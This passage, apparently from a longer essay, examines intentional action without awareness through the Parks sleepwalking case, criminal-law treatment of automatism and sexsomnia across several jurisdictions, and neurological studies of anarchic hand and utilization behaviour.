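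On this view, Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent woman or that she was begging him to stop. He therefore could not weigh these facts against what he cared about, and the stabbing did not express his values. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, argue that people who cannot assess their actions in this way lack the control that responsibility requires. They leave open whether people may be indirectly responsible for actions that follow a script, because learning the script required consciousness.

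Action scripts explain the drive well, but they explain the emails less well, because practice at typing doesn't supply the words of a new invitation. They explain the killing least well, because Parks had no practised routine for stabbing people. Levy, whom Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci quote, answers that violence may begin when something interrupts a script and the sleepwalker interprets the interruption as a threat. But someone who takes something for a threat and fights it off has something very like a belief and a desire. Levy attributes the stabbing to low-level motor representations and not to Parks's own beliefs. That may be true, but nothing we know about the attack establishes it.

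Levy's condition concerns the facts as the agent takes them to be. If Parks dreamed that he was defending himself, we can excuse him without the argument about values, just as we would excuse a waking person who honestly believed the same thing. Ignorance is a good excuse when the person would have acted differently if he had known the truth, and Parks's distress afterwards suggests that he would have.

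If Parks dreamed that he was killing his mother-in-law and meant to do it, he could not say that he had mistaken her for someone else. He would have to argue that the intention was not really his because it did not express his values. Levy and Bayne lean towards this view. They agree with St Augustine that nobody can sin in a dream, and they doubt that the violent motives people have in dreams reveal what they are like. But Augustine also wrote in his *Confessions* that he often resisted temptation in his sleep by remembering his resolution to be chaste. New mothers who search the bed in their sleep for a lost baby also seem to be moved by something they care about deeply. Some sleepers may therefore have access to part of what they value, so the claim that sleepwalkers' actions never express their values is too strong.

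### Marginal responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci argue that Parks's behaviour was not involuntary, because he used skills that had taken him years to learn and knowledge that few other people had, such as the way to the house. Classing his drive with reflexes and epileptic fits, as they say Moore does, cannot explain these features. They add that there is no reason to assume that he lacked a desire to drive his car, or that his beliefs and desires did not cause him to drive it.

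Their objection to the comparison with reflexes is convincing, but it gives weaker support to the claim that Parks acted intentionally. Having no reason to deny that he had the right beliefs and desires isn't evidence that he had them. Even if those beliefs and desires did cause the drive, it might not have been intentional, just as Davidson's climber loosens his hold because of a belief and a desire but doesn't do so intentionally.

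They agree that the jury was right to acquit Parks and that blaming him would be inappropriate. But they don't think he could treat the killing as merely bad luck that happened to involve him. They extend the philosopher David Shoemaker's work on people who can fairly be held responsible in some ways but not others, and argue that Parks had "marginal responsibility". In their view, his victims' family could reasonably feel some resentment towards him, although strangers could not, and he owed the family more than sorrow.

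To show that causing a death is not enough for this, they imagine a sleepwalker called Sam Parks, who wanders out of his front door and bumps into an elderly passer-by, who falls and dies. They think her relatives would have less reason to resent him because he met her by chance. The real Parks went to a house he knew, while worried about a conversation he was going to have there.

This connection with his waking life seems too slight to make Parks marginally responsible. His worries may explain why he went to that house, but they do not make the killing a response to the people in it. The possibility that he was dreaming is a better argument for marginal responsibility. A man who kills a relative in the honest and reasonable belief that she is a burglar has acted intentionally, though he did not intentionally kill her. Most people would not blame him, but they would expect him to answer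 to her family in a way that a bystander need not. If Parks was fighting an intruder in a dream, he was in much the same position.

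## How criminal law treats acts done without consciousness

The judges in Kenneth Parks's case had to decide whether he had acted voluntarily, not whether he had acted intentionally in Davidson's or Anscombe's sense. If he had acted involuntarily, they also had to decide whether he could go free. In much of the English-speaking world, a person who acted involuntarily may go free or may face detention in hospital, depending on what caused the behaviour. Courts have disagreed for decades about which outcome should apply to sleepwalkers.

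### Voluntariness and intent

To convict someone of a serious crime, the prosecution normally has to prove that they did the forbidden act and had a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to kill. The voluntariness requirement applies to the act. A golfer who swings his club and hits a bystander he hadn't seen has acted voluntarily, though he didn't intend to hit anyone. If his arm jerks in a seizure and hits her, he has not acted voluntarily, so the court doesn't need to consider what he intended. The difference matters most for offences such as speeding, which often require no guilty state of mind. A driver can be convicted of speeding even if she didn't mean to speed, but she may avoid conviction by showing that she had passed out.

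In Davidson's terms, the voluntariness requirement roughly concerns whether there was an action at all, while intent concerns whether the action was intentional under the description in the charge. The match is inexact because judges define voluntary acts by reference to will and consciousness, not reasons.

The best-known definition of an involuntary act comes from the English judge Lord Denning, in the 1961 case of Bratty. As quoted in *R. v. Parks*, he defined it as an act "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm, or one done by someone "who is not conscious of what he is doing", such as a sleepwalker. The two kinds differ in control, because a sleepwalker may steer a car quite well without being aware that he is doing it.

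American lawyers often start from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Under section 2.01, a person can be guilty only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they could have done. Voluntary acts do not include reflexes, convulsions, movements during unconsciousness or sleep, conduct under hypnosis, or any other movement that does not come from the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". A waking person's habitual movements therefore count as voluntary even if she pays them no attention. The conduct only has to include a voluntary act, so a driver who falls asleep and hits someone may still be guilty because she chose to keep driving when she felt sleepy.

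The word "otherwise" implies that movements during sleep never come from effort or determination, not even the habitual kind. That is hard to reconcile with Parks's drive to his parents-in-law's house. If he drove there asleep, he presumably relied on the same habits as a waking driver who is thinking about something else, yet the Code treats only the waking driver's movements as voluntary.

### Outright acquittal and the special verdict

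Lawyers call involuntary behaviour "insane automatism" if a disease of the mind caused it, and "sane automatism" if something else did, such as a blow to the head. Sane automatism leads to an outright acquittal, while insane automatism leads to a special verdict, known in England as "not guilty by reason of insanity", after which a court may be able to order treatment or detention. "Disease of the mind" is a legal term, not a medical one, and judges have applied it to epilepsy and even to diabetes.

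English judges set out the test for insanity in 1843, in the M'Naghten rules. The accused has to show that a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Sleepwalkers who don't know what they are doing meet this test if their condition counts as a disease of the mind.

The Bratty case settled who has to prove what when a defendant claims automatism. George Bratty had strangled a young woman and said that a blackness had come over him. His medical evidence suggested only one cause, a form of epilepsy, which the judges treated as a disease of the mind, so he could not also rely on sane automatism. Courts presume that people act voluntarily, so the accused must first produce some evidence that he did not. If the evidence points to sane automatism, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, but if it points to insane automatism, the accused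 has to prove that his insane automatism is more likely than not.

This difference can decide a case. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that the accused was asleep. It should acquit him if the judge has classed his condition as sane automatism and convict him if the judge has classed it as insane. The classification therefore affects whether sleepwalkers go to prison as well as whether they go to hospital. Hospital may not be better than prison. One commentator told the NZ Herald that someone facing three or four years in prison could spend 20 in a secure clinic after an insanity verdict.

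### Why the court acquitted Parks

On appeal, the prosecution argued that sleepwalking was a disease of the mind and that Parks should therefore have received the special verdict. The Canadian Supreme Court judges who decided the appeal all agreed that the acquittal should stand, and Justice La Forest gave the fullest reasons. He treated automatism as part of the voluntariness requirement. Although lawyers call automatism a defence, a person who raises it is denying that the prosecution has proved its case.

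Judges had developed two tests for a disease of the mind. One was the internal-cause test, which the Canadian Supreme Court adopted in 1980 in the case of Rabey, a student who hit a classmate with a rock after reading a letter in which she wrote dismissively of him. His lawyers said the shock had put him in a dissociated state. A narrow majority held that the ordinary stresses and disappointments of life do not count as an external cause, so any such state must have come from his own psychological make-up. The majority adopted the reasoning of Justice Martin in the court below, who had nevertheless classed sleepwalking separately, as sane automatism. He did not need to decide that point, because Rabey had been awake.

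The continuing-danger test comes from Denning's opinion in Bratty. He proposed that any mental disorder that has led to violence and is prone to recur is a disease of the mind. This fits awkwardly with his use of sleepwalking as an ordinary example of automatism, since a sleepwalker may well be violent more than once.

La Forest thought that both tests aimed to protect the public, because a weakness within a person is more likely to cause trouble again than a chance blow to the head. But he found the internal-cause test unhelpful for sleepwalkers. The prosecution blamed the attack on internal causes, which it listed as an inherited susceptibility, worry, exercise and lack of sleep. La Forest replied that a sleeping person cannot use his conscious mind to cope with such strains, so they might affect him much as concussion affects someone who is awake. The analogy is strained, because Parks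 had been awake while most of those pressures built up.

The evidence about danger was stronger. Roger Broughton, a sleep specialist, testified that the risk of another seriously violent episode was infinitesimal and that the medical literature contained no case of such a recurrence. La Forest treated the risk of recurrence as one factor among several, and he saw no sign that Parks was faking or that an acquittal would encourage many similar claims. At that time the prosecution had to prove a disease of the mind, and it had not done so.

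Chief Justice Lamer relied more simply on the medical witnesses, who had all denied that sleepwalking was an illness. But the statistics did not reassure him, because the chance that Parks would kill someone in his sleep had also been infinitesimal before he did it. Lamer wanted the trial judge to consider an order to keep the peace, perhaps one requiring regular visits to a sleep specialist. Most of his colleagues refused. Justice Sopinka doubted that a court could restrict an acquitted man's freedom because of a remote possibility.

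Both Lamer and La Forest said that a court might class sleepwalking as a disease of the mind in another case, on different evidence, so their decision did not guarantee that another sleepwalker would go free, even one who had behaved exactly as Parks did.

### Burgess, Stone and Luedecke

The English Court of Appeal had already reached the opposite result in 1991, when it upheld the insanity verdict from Burgess's trial. Burgess and a friend had fallen asleep while watching a video, and she woke to find him hitting her on the head with the video recorder. One of his own experts had described sleepwalking as an abnormality of brain function that might recur, and a prosecution expert had said it was treatable.

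Crown Law's *Respondent's Submissions on Appeal* (2024), the prosecution's argument in a later New Zealand case, quotes the English judges in Burgess's case. They accepted that sleep is normal but said that violence in sleep is not. They also accepted that his actions were purposeful and that his mind was controlling them to some extent, though he was not consciously aware of what he was doing. They thought he was unlikely to be seriously violent again, so the risk of further violence cannot explain why he received a special verdict and Parks an acquittal. The judges gave much more weight to the internal cause of his violence than to that risk.

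The internal-cause test also produces odd results for diabetics, because it can treat two people with the same illness differently even though neither knows what he is doing. Insulin can lower a diabetic's blood sugar so far that he loses control of his actions. Because insulin comes from outside the body, he may be acquitted outright. Starr (2024), in *Sexsomnia and the legal defence of automatism in New South Wales*, points out that a diabetic whose blood sugar rises because he has not taken his medication cannot plead sane automatism.

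The Supreme Court of Canada changed the country's law on automatism in *R. v. Stone (B.T.)* (1999). Bert Stone had stabbed his wife 47 times after she insulted him, and claimed to have done so in an automatic state. Five of the nine judges upheld his conviction for manslaughter. They ruled that anyone who pleads sane or insane automatism must prove on the balance of probabilities that he acted involuntarily. They conceded that this limits the presumption of innocence but considered the limit justified. They also required psychiatric evidence, and told trial judges to discuss with juries how easily people might feign automatism.

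The majority also redefined automatism. Experts had told the court that in medicine "unconscious" means "flat on the floor", which does not describe someone wielding a knife. The judges therefore defined automatism as a state of impaired consciousness in which a person can act but has no voluntary control over the action. They wrote that "voluntariness, rather than consciousness, is the key legal element".

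Nine years later, the Ontario Court of Appeal's *R. v. Luedecke (J.)* (2008) showed how much this had changed the legal position of people who act while asleep. At a party, Jan Luedecke had sex with a sleeping woman, who woke, screamed and pushed him off. She later described him as dazed and incoherent, as if someone had just woken him. The trial judge accepted that he had sexsomnia and acquitted him, relying on an expert who said that sleep disorders of this kind are not mental disorders.

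The appeal judges set the acquittal aside. They explained that since Stone, a trial judge must start by assuming that a disease of the mind caused the automatism, then see whether the evidence shows otherwise. The judge must consider whether the trigger is likely to recur, as well as whether the person is likely to be violent again. Luedecke had a hereditary condition and a long history of sexual behaviour in his sleep, and the events that triggered it were likely to recur. The appeal judges thought the law allowed only the special verdict, which Canadians now call "not criminally responsible on account of mental disorder". They could not impose it themselves, so they ordered a new trial limited to the choice between that verdict and an outright acquittal.

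Parks had relatives with sleep problems, and he too might well receive the special verdict today. The consequences would be less severe than in 1987, when the authorities could detain someone indefinitely after an insanity verdict. Canadian courts and review boards must now release the person unconditionally unless there is evidence of a real risk of serious harm. The Ontario Court of Appeal gave this reform as part of the reason judges had come to prefer the special verdict. It allows courts and review boards to assess properly, after the trial, how dangerous the person is. But a man like Luedecke is still found to have a mental disorder because of a condition that his own doctor did not regard as one.

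### Sexsomnia in New Zealand and New South Wales

The most important recent ruling comes from New Zealand. Damin Cook had sex with a sleeping woman after he and others had put her to bed drunk during a party at his flat in Christchurch. He denied it until a DNA test, then accepted that it had happened and said at his trial that he had been asleep. The judge followed an earlier appeal ruling in the case of Tony Cameron and classed Cook's defence as insane automatism, which meant Cook had to prove it. The jury convicted him, and he is serving seven years.

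In *Hearing 23 and 24 July 2024 Appellant submissions* (2024), Cook's lawyers quoted the court in Cameron's case, which found no external cause and considered recurrence "near-inevitable" without treatment. They asked the Supreme Court to limit "disease of the mind" to serious mental illness, arguing that the insanity defence was meant for people who choose what to do under a delusion, not for people who make no choice. Crown Law replied that the older distinction, between a recurring internal cause and an accident that could happen to anyone, protects the public.

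The Supreme Court heard the case in July 2024 and, according to Courts of New Zealand's *Damin Peter Cook v The King*, dismissed the appeal on 28 April 2025. The Lawyer Mag's *Supreme Court dismisses appeal using sexsomnia as insanity defence* summarises the reasons. The judges saw no sign that the insanity rules were meant to exclude unconscious people. They also thought a narrow definition would hurt some defendants by denying them the insanity defence because their illness was not serious enough. Like their Canadian colleagues, they accepted that making Cook prove his defence limited the presumption of innocence, but found the limit justified.

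The NZ Herald notes that the appeal judges in Cameron's case left the classification to the evidence about each defendant, so the ruling does not make every case of sexsomnia a case of insanity. The same article says the jury agreed that Cook was not asleep. The jury only had to find that he had failed to show that he probably was.

If Cook had been tried in New South Wales instead of New Zealand, the prosecution would probably have had to prove that he was awake. In 2022 the state's Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the acquittal of a father, known as DB, who had sexually touched his daughter. The prosecution accepted that he was asleep but argued for the special verdict instead of an acquittal. It relied on a 2020 statute under which a mental health impairment can include a "disturbance" of volition. One judge answered that nobody has volition while asleep, so a sleepwalker lacks nothing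 that other sleepers have. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Automatism*, a guide for trial judges, now lists sleepwalking as sane automatism, citing the case.

The Ontario judges who first upheld Parks's acquittal argued that sleep, not sleepwalking, had impaired his mind. Sleep explains why sleepwalkers don't know what they are doing, but not why they get up and do it, since other sleepers stay in bed. A judge who thinks the lack of awareness needs explaining will find only ordinary sleep, while one who thinks the behaviour needs explaining will find a disorder, as the English judges did in Burgess. Both descriptions of sleepwalking are accurate, and the medical evidence doesn't require a judge to choose one of them.

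In 2024 a Sydney judge sitting without a jury acquitted Aaron Mendis of 15 charges, most of them sexual offences involving three boys. Starr quotes the judge as finding a "reasonable possibility" that Mendis was asleep each time, which was enough to acquit him. A Sydney jury also acquitted Timothy Rowland of rape. NewsX reports that the judge, John Pickering, told the jury that the law should not punish people for acts they cannot control. The Independent reports concern in Australia and elsewhere that people accused of sex crimes may use this defence to escape justice.

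That worry is hard to settle, because there is rarely direct evidence that someone was asleep. The experts on both sides in Cook's case agreed that overnight recordings seldom capture an episode, so a normal recording proves little. Lawyers therefore argue about how purposeful the behaviour looked. A former partner of Cook's told the court that he would stop when she stirred and start again when she seemed to be asleep, and the prosecution used this to suggest that he had been awake. In an Australian case that Stacks Law Firm describes, a man moved silently through a house he had never entered and assaulted a woman in her bedroom. The prosecution's expert said that a sleepwalker would not behave in such a goal-directed way, but the judge still had a reasonable doubt and acquitted him.

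The expert's inference that the person was awake is weak if it relies only on his having a goal, since sleepwalkers often seem to have one. Stopping whenever somebody might notice is better evidence of wakefulness. It suggests that he understands his situation and has something to hide, which takes much more awareness than moving around furniture.

### Driving without awareness

Some defendants have pleaded automatism although they were awake. In the early 1990s a lorry driver drove about 700 metres along the hard shoulder of an English motorway and hit a parked van, killing two people. The jury acquitted him after a psychologist testified in his defence about "driving without awareness", a trance-like state that long, monotonous journeys can bring on. Drivers in this state keep steering but take in very little of the road ahead.

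The Attorney-General then asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law in Attorney-General's Reference (No. 2 of 1992). The court held that driving without awareness is not automatism, which requires a total destruction of voluntary control. Reduced or partial control is not enough, and the lorry driver had been steering. The psychologist had also agreed that a strong stimulus usually brings drivers out of this state. A driver who reaches home with no memory of the road would therefore have had no defence of automatism if she had run somebody over. She would have no such defence under the Model Penal Code either, because her steering was habitual.

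But Parks also steered while sleepwalking, and for much further. If steering shows that a person has kept some voluntary control, sleepwalkers who drive should not be able to plead automatism either. The courts' best reply, suggested by Levy and Bayne's account, is that an inattentive driver can take over when something unexpected happens, while a sleepwalker cannot. That is a sensible distinction, but it makes "total destruction" of control a misleading description of what happens to sleepwalkers.

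### Consciousness, control or future danger

Judges' statements give some support to the view that courts test for consciousness. Denning excused the sleepwalker because he is "not conscious of what he is doing", and the English judges in Burgess found that the defendant had a defect of reason even though his movements had a purpose. The Model Penal Code does not count movements during unconsciousness or sleep as voluntary acts, regardless of how well the person controlled them.

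Courts don't convict sleepwalkers who were dreaming, though, so consciousness in the law can't mean experience. In 1950 an Australian woman, Mrs Cogdon, dreamed that soldiers had come into the house and that one of them was attacking her daughter. She fetched an axe and killed her daughter. The jury acquitted her on the ground that the killing was not her act. She reported an experience and a reason for using the axe, but she did not know what she was really doing. That kind of knowledge is closer to Block's access consciousness.

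In Fain v. Commonwealth (1879), an older American case, the Kentucky Court of Appeals dealt with dreamers more carefully. A man had shot a hotel porter who was trying to wake him. The court said the jury should acquit him if he had been unconscious, because he would not be responsible for the act, or if, in his confused state, he had thought he was defending himself against an attack. The second excuse assumes that he acted for a reason but was mistaken about the facts. It would have suited Mrs Cogdon better than the one she was given.

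There is a stronger case that the law requires control. A man having a convulsion may be fully aware of it, but his movements are still involuntary. The lorry driver was barely aware of the road, and the judges held that he could be guilty because he kept some control. The Supreme Court of Canada explicitly chose voluntariness over consciousness. However, sleepwalkers do control their movements in one sense, since they climb stairs and avoid furniture. They seem to lack the ability to stop or change course because of what they are really doing. That kind of control depends on knowing what one is doing, which is the main reason awareness of the facts matters to the courts.

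Future danger helps to explain which kind of acquittal a sleepwalker receives. Denning gave it as the reason for sending some people to hospital, and it was the main consideration in Luedecke. But it does not explain the outcome in Burgess, where the judges thought the defendant unlikely to be seriously violent again, and New South Wales courts acquit sleepwalkers outright even when they have done the same thing before. In Rabey, Justice Martin pointed out that a serious mental disorder still counts as one even if it is unlikely to recur. The chance that someone will repeat an act also does not show whether he did it voluntarily the first time.

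Courts generally acquit sleepwalkers because they lacked control. They also consider how dangerous sleepwalkers are when deciding whether to release them, though inconsistently. Neither decision requires the court to find that the person acted without a goal or reason, and the judges in Burgess said that his behaviour was purposive. A verdict of automatism is therefore poor evidence that the person did not act intentionally.

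## Patients whose hand acts against their will and patients who use whatever they see

In *The anarchic hand*, Della Sala (2005) describes a dinner with one of his patients, Mrs GP, and her family. While they were discussing her condition, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. She was dismayed and begged the hand not to embarrass her again, but a little later it grabbed the ice cream that her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and in the struggle the ice cream fell on the floor. Mrs GP apologised profusely and said that the hand had a mind of its own.

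Courts excuse sleepwalkers largely because sleepwalkers don't know what they are really doing. Mrs GP, who had an anarchic hand, knew what her left hand was doing and wanted it to stop. In this condition, brain damage leaves one hand making purposeful movements that the patient disowns and cannot stop at will. Other patients have utilization behaviour, which usually follows frontal lobe damage. They pick up and use objects they see, without being asked, and find nothing odd in it.

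### Anarchic and alien hands

Della Sala's patient Mrs GC used to hit her anarchic hand and talk to it angrily. Another patient had trouble choosing a television channel because his left hand pressed a different button as soon as his right hand had selected one.

Many doctors call an anarchic hand an "alien hand", but Della Sala reserves that name for patients who feel that the hand is not part of their body. He traces the confusion to a mistranslation from French. Patients with an anarchic hand accept that the hand is theirs and disown only its movements. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection* (2021), a report on a single patient, notes that some of these patients also find the arm strange, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp. But the two feelings can occur separately, and only the disowned movements raise a question about action.

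### Where the damage is

For many years, doctors blamed the anarchic hand on damage to the corpus callosum, the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. The right half controls the left hand, but the left half does much of the planning of complex movements, so cutting the connection might leave the left hand without proper direction. The neurologist Todd Feinberg suggested that such a patient may have two consciousnesses. If so, when Mrs GP's hand took the ice cream, one consciousness might have been acting intentionally, but not the one that apologised.

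Della Sala rejects this explanation because it predicts that right-handed people can only have an anarchic left hand, but some have an anarchic right hand. Damage to the corpus callosum therefore can't be the only cause, though it may be the cause in some patients. Della Sala and his colleagues reviewed 39 detailed cases and found that most patients had damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe, on the side of the brain opposite the affected hand. The damage centred on the supplementary motor area, which helps turn intentions into movements.

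*Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome*, a 2025 review that uses "alien hand" in the broad sense, describes three forms. After damage to the corpus callosum, one hand interferes with what the other is doing. After frontal damage, the hand compulsively grasps and uses objects. After damage further back in the brain, the arm may float upwards, the fingers may writhe aimlessly, and the limb may feel strange to the patient. A rising arm is much less like an action than a hand that takes someone's ice cream, so philosophers who write about the condition mostly mean the grasping form.

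### Why objects set the hand moving

The most influential explanation relies on a division of labour between two parts of the frontal lobes. Della Sala illustrates it with an experiment on monkeys that had learned to press buttons in a certain order. Sometimes lights showed them which button to press next, and sometimes they had to remember. The monkeys made the same movements in both cases, but cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when they worked from memory, and cells in the premotor cortex, further out to the side, were more active when they followed the lights. According to the theory, if the supplementary motor area is damaged, the premotor cortex takes over and the hand on the opposite side of the body from the damage responds to whatever is nearby.

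Healthy people also prepare to grasp things they have no wish to pick up. They respond slightly faster with the right hand when they see a pan whose handle points to the right, even if the handle is irrelevant to their task. Normally the brain suppresses these preparations before they turn into movements. In *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome*, McBride, Sumner and colleagues (2013) tested whether this suppression had failed in a 72-year-old woman they call SA. She had a degenerative brain disease, and her right hand grasped anything that came near, even when she tried to stop it.

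In the first experiment, SA held a pressure cuff in each hand and looked at pictures of household objects. She had to squeeze the left one for kitchen objects and the right one for tools, and ignore which way the handles pointed. Her right hand responded 76 milliseconds faster when the handle suited that hand than when it suited her left. The average difference in healthy older people was 14 milliseconds.

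In the second experiment, an arrow appeared for a twentieth of a second before a pattern of lines covered it, too briefly for SA to identify it reliably. A second arrow then showed her which hand to squeeze with. In healthy people, the hidden arrow at first speeds up the response it points to, but soon slows it down, apparently because the brain has suppressed a movement it had begun to prepare. SA's left hand showed this reversal, but the hidden arrow was still speeding up her right hand's responses more than a second after it had appeared.

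SA presumably could not have suppressed these responses deliberately, because she did not know which way the hidden arrow pointed. The process missing in her right hand was therefore automatic, and her involuntary grasping may not be a failure of willpower. The results fit the theory well, but they come from one woman, who squeezed cuffs rather than grasping objects. McBride and colleagues met three other patients with the same disease whose symptoms were too severe for the tasks.

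The suppression may also depend on what the patient is trying to do. McBride and colleagues describe a patient with two anarchic hands whom Jane Riddoch's team had studied earlier. When the team asked the patient to pick up a cup with the right hand, the left hand often took it instead if the handle was on the left. These errors were less common when the patient only had to point at the cup. According to *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup* (2018), they were also less common when the cup was upside down.

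### Three patients followed for several months

In *Anarchy in the brain*, Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024) looked for features that different forms of the anarchic hand have in common. They studied a 78-year-old man, AA, and two women, BG (71) and VR (47). All three had an anarchic left hand and had suffered damage to the right side of the brain during or after surgery. A neuropsychologist and a physiotherapist watched them in rehabilitation, in daily activities and at rest, and interviewed them about their symptoms. They did so two and four months after the damage, and again at seven months for AA.

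At two months, all three patients had a hand that was drawn to nearby objects and grasped them. Their left arms also rose involuntarily, and they had difficulty using both hands together, making precise movements and performing movements in sequence. None felt that the hand belonged to someone else, and none showed utilization behaviour. Only VR spoke of her hand as if it were a person. By seven months, AA's hand no longer reached for or grasped objects, but his arm still rose and he still made repetitive movements. An anarchic hand can therefore stop responding to objects while the patient still lacks full control of it.

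Scans showed almost no overlap in the grey matter that the three patients had lost. VR's damage was towards the front of the brain and AA's towards the back. Pacella and colleagues then used maps of nerve fibres in healthy people to estimate which connections each patient had lost. All three had probably lost connections in the rear part of the corpus callosum, in long tracts between the front and back of the brain, and in the tract that runs down to the spinal cord. These shared losses could explain why such different injuries produce similar symptoms. But the researchers did not compare these patients with people who had similar damage but no anarchic hand, so they could not show that the lost connections caused the symptoms.

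Pacella and colleagues conclude that the anarchic hand is a disorder of the awareness of intention. In their view, patients know that the hand is moving but are unaware that they are the source of the movement. This assumes that patients are the source, which philosophers dispute. The scans are equally compatible with patients having no intention to move the hand, and therefore no intention of which they could be unaware.

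### Knives, candles and a mirror

VR had already taken part in a study of whether circumstances could change what her hand did. In *Contextual bottom-up and implicit top-down modulation of anarchic hand syndrome*, Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2015) report that she had lost almost all of her right supplementary motor area. While she ate with a fork in her right hand, her left hand took hold of the food. During a medical examination, it went into the pocket of the doctor's white coat. She used her right hand to hold the left one down or to take things back from it.

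The experimenters asked VR to keep both hands still, palms down on a table, and moved objects towards the left one. Half of the objects were harmless, such as a glass, an unlit candle and closed scissors. The rest were dangerous, such as a broken glass, a lit candle and a knife. Over 133 trials, her left hand stayed still significantly more often when the object was dangerous. It never grasped the sharp part of the knife or the broken glass, and it moved away from the candle flame.

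In another test, VR watched her hand either directly or in a mirror. With the mirror, her hand stayed still more often and reached out to touch objects less often, but it did not grasp significantly fewer of them. Moro and colleagues suggest that the unusual viewpoint made the objects less likely to trigger her movements.

VR could not control her hand at will, but its movements depended on more than whether an object was present. Moro and colleagues think the dangerous objects may have triggered an automatic avoidance response, though they do not rule out an effect of attention or emotion. The difference between dangerous and harmless objects was only just statistically significant, and VR was the only patient tested.

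### Patients who use whatever they see

The French neurologist François Lhermitte named utilization behaviour in 1983. He would put an everyday object within reach of a patient's hands, say nothing and watch. A healthy person would probably ask what to do with it, but these patients used it. When Lhermitte put three pairs of glasses in front of one man, one after another, the man put on each pair without taking off the others. A 52-year-old woman picked up a syringe she noticed in Lhermitte's consulting room. When he took off his jacket and undid his trousers, she bent down to give him an injection.

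In *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986), Lhermitte observed two patients in everyday settings, including a lecture room, a garden and his own apartment. He told one patient that the apartment was a museum, and the man began to comment on the pictures as if they were on display. The patient then noticed a hammer and nails, knocked a nail into the wall and hung up a painting that had been standing on the floor.

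When Lhermitte asked patients why they had done such things, they said they had thought they had to, or that he wanted them to. They may have been right that he wanted something, since a doctor who silently hands someone an object seems to be inviting them to use it. Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilization behaviour*, therefore gave a patient other tasks and did not draw his attention to the objects nearby. He still picked them up and used them, most often in the short gaps between tasks, so an implied invitation cannot fully explain his behaviour.

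It may explain some other cases, though. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews a study by Jérémy Besnard and colleagues of 60 people with brain damage, 30 of whom had damage to the frontal lobes. Three of these 30 showed utilization behaviour when tested with Lhermitte's method, and none did when tested with the method of Shallice and colleagues. Besnard and colleagues suggest that patients misjudge what the examiner expects of them. In another study, however, two thirds of patients with one form of frontotemporal dementia used objects while they were supposed to be doing something else, so the behaviour probably has more than one cause.

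Della Sala describes a man with damage to both supplementary motor areas who noticed an apple and a knife on the examiner's desk, peeled the apple and ate it. When the examiner asked why, he said it was there. He agreed that he had just finished eating, and he thought the apple was the examiner's, but he gave the same explanation. On another occasion he emptied the examiner's wallet and read out the national insurance number, while acknowledging that the wallet wasn't his.

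Because of patients like this one, Della Sala suggests that damage to one supplementary motor area produces an anarchic hand and damage to both produces utilization behaviour. This does not fit all the cases. Both patients in Lhermitte's 1986 study had damage on only one side, and Iaccarino and colleagues list patients whose damage was elsewhere, including the thalamus, deep in the brain.

### Similar triggers, opposite experiences

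In a 2007 paper, Pacherie asks why patients with these two conditions experience their behaviour so differently. In both, seeing an object triggers a skilful but inappropriate movement that the patient fails to hold back. But patients with an anarchic hand complain about the movement and struggle to stop it, while patients with utilization behaviour are neither surprised nor annoyed, and justify what they have done.

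The motor system predicts what a movement will feel like and compares the prediction with what happens. According to one theory of agentive experience, a person feels that they made the movement if the two match. But Pacherie points out that this mechanism seems to work normally in both conditions, since the patients move accurately and correct their movements as they go. The theory therefore predicts that both groups will feel that they are acting.

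On a rival theory, people interpret their own behaviour much as they interpret other people's, by asking whether it makes sense given what they believe and want. A woman who sees her hand put fish bones in her mouth disowns the action because she cannot fit it into her picture of herself. The theory implies that people with utilization behaviour are bad at checking their actions against such a picture. Pacherie finds some evidence for this in the impersonal reasons they give. They say only that it was the thing to do, whereas other people with brain damage often invent wishes of their own to explain odd behaviour.

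Pacherie thinks this still leaves something out. Healthy people sometimes find themselves doing something they did not mean to do, but they don't disown it, mainly because they can stop. One man with an anarchic hand complained that it did things just before he intended to do them. Its movements fitted his aims, so if that were enough, he would have accepted them as his own.

Pacherie therefore proposes that people also have a distinctive experience of carrying out their own intentions. Patients with an anarchic hand can still form intentions, but their intentions do not control that hand, so they experience their will as powerless. Patients with utilization behaviour have largely lost the ability to form intentions. Lhermitte found them inert and apathetic when nothing around them prompted them to act. Pacherie argues that because they no longer will their actions, they cannot experience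 any of them as unwilled.

This explains the contrast better than either theory does alone. The direct evidence for a separate experience of willing is more limited. It comes mainly from experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated the supplementary motor area, and some patients felt an urge to move without moving. That suggests the area contributes to the experience of being about to act, but not that it produces the experience Pacherie describes.

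If Pacherie is right, the fact that someone feels no conflict is weak evidence that they are in control. The man who ate the apple never complained that his hands were disobeying him, but he seems to have had less control over his behaviour overall than Mrs GP, who could still use her right hand as she wanted.

### Bayne's reasons for denying that the patient wills the movement

In *Against Unconscious Volition*, the philosopher Tim Bayne (2024) denies that patients will the movements of an anarchic hand. He accepts that the movements have goals and that something in the patient's brain represents those goals and guides the hand towards them. But he argues that such a representation counts as the patient's own will only if it is properly connected to her beliefs, intentions and commitments. This is part of a wider argument that willing must be conscious.

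Bayne points out that objects trigger the movements, rather than the movements originating in the patient. He compares them to movements a surgeon produces by stimulating the brain directly. This reason is weak on its own because, as he acknowledges, objects also trigger a great deal of ordinary behaviour, such as when someone who has given up sugar reaches for a doughnut at an office party. It also doesn't cover every case. VR's left hand once pulled her trousers down while her right hand was pulling them up, which looks more like a response to what she was doing than to the sight of an object.

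His next, stronger reason is that the hand acts against what the patient knows and wants. One patient's hand lifted a cup of tea to her lips although she knew it was too hot to drink. Another's hand took hold of the steering wheel while the patient was driving.

Bayne says he would keep his hands in his pockets if someone told him that the doughnut was poisoned, or offered him a million dollars to leave it alone. To the best of his knowledge, neither would affect an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to restrain it physically, perhaps by sitting on it.

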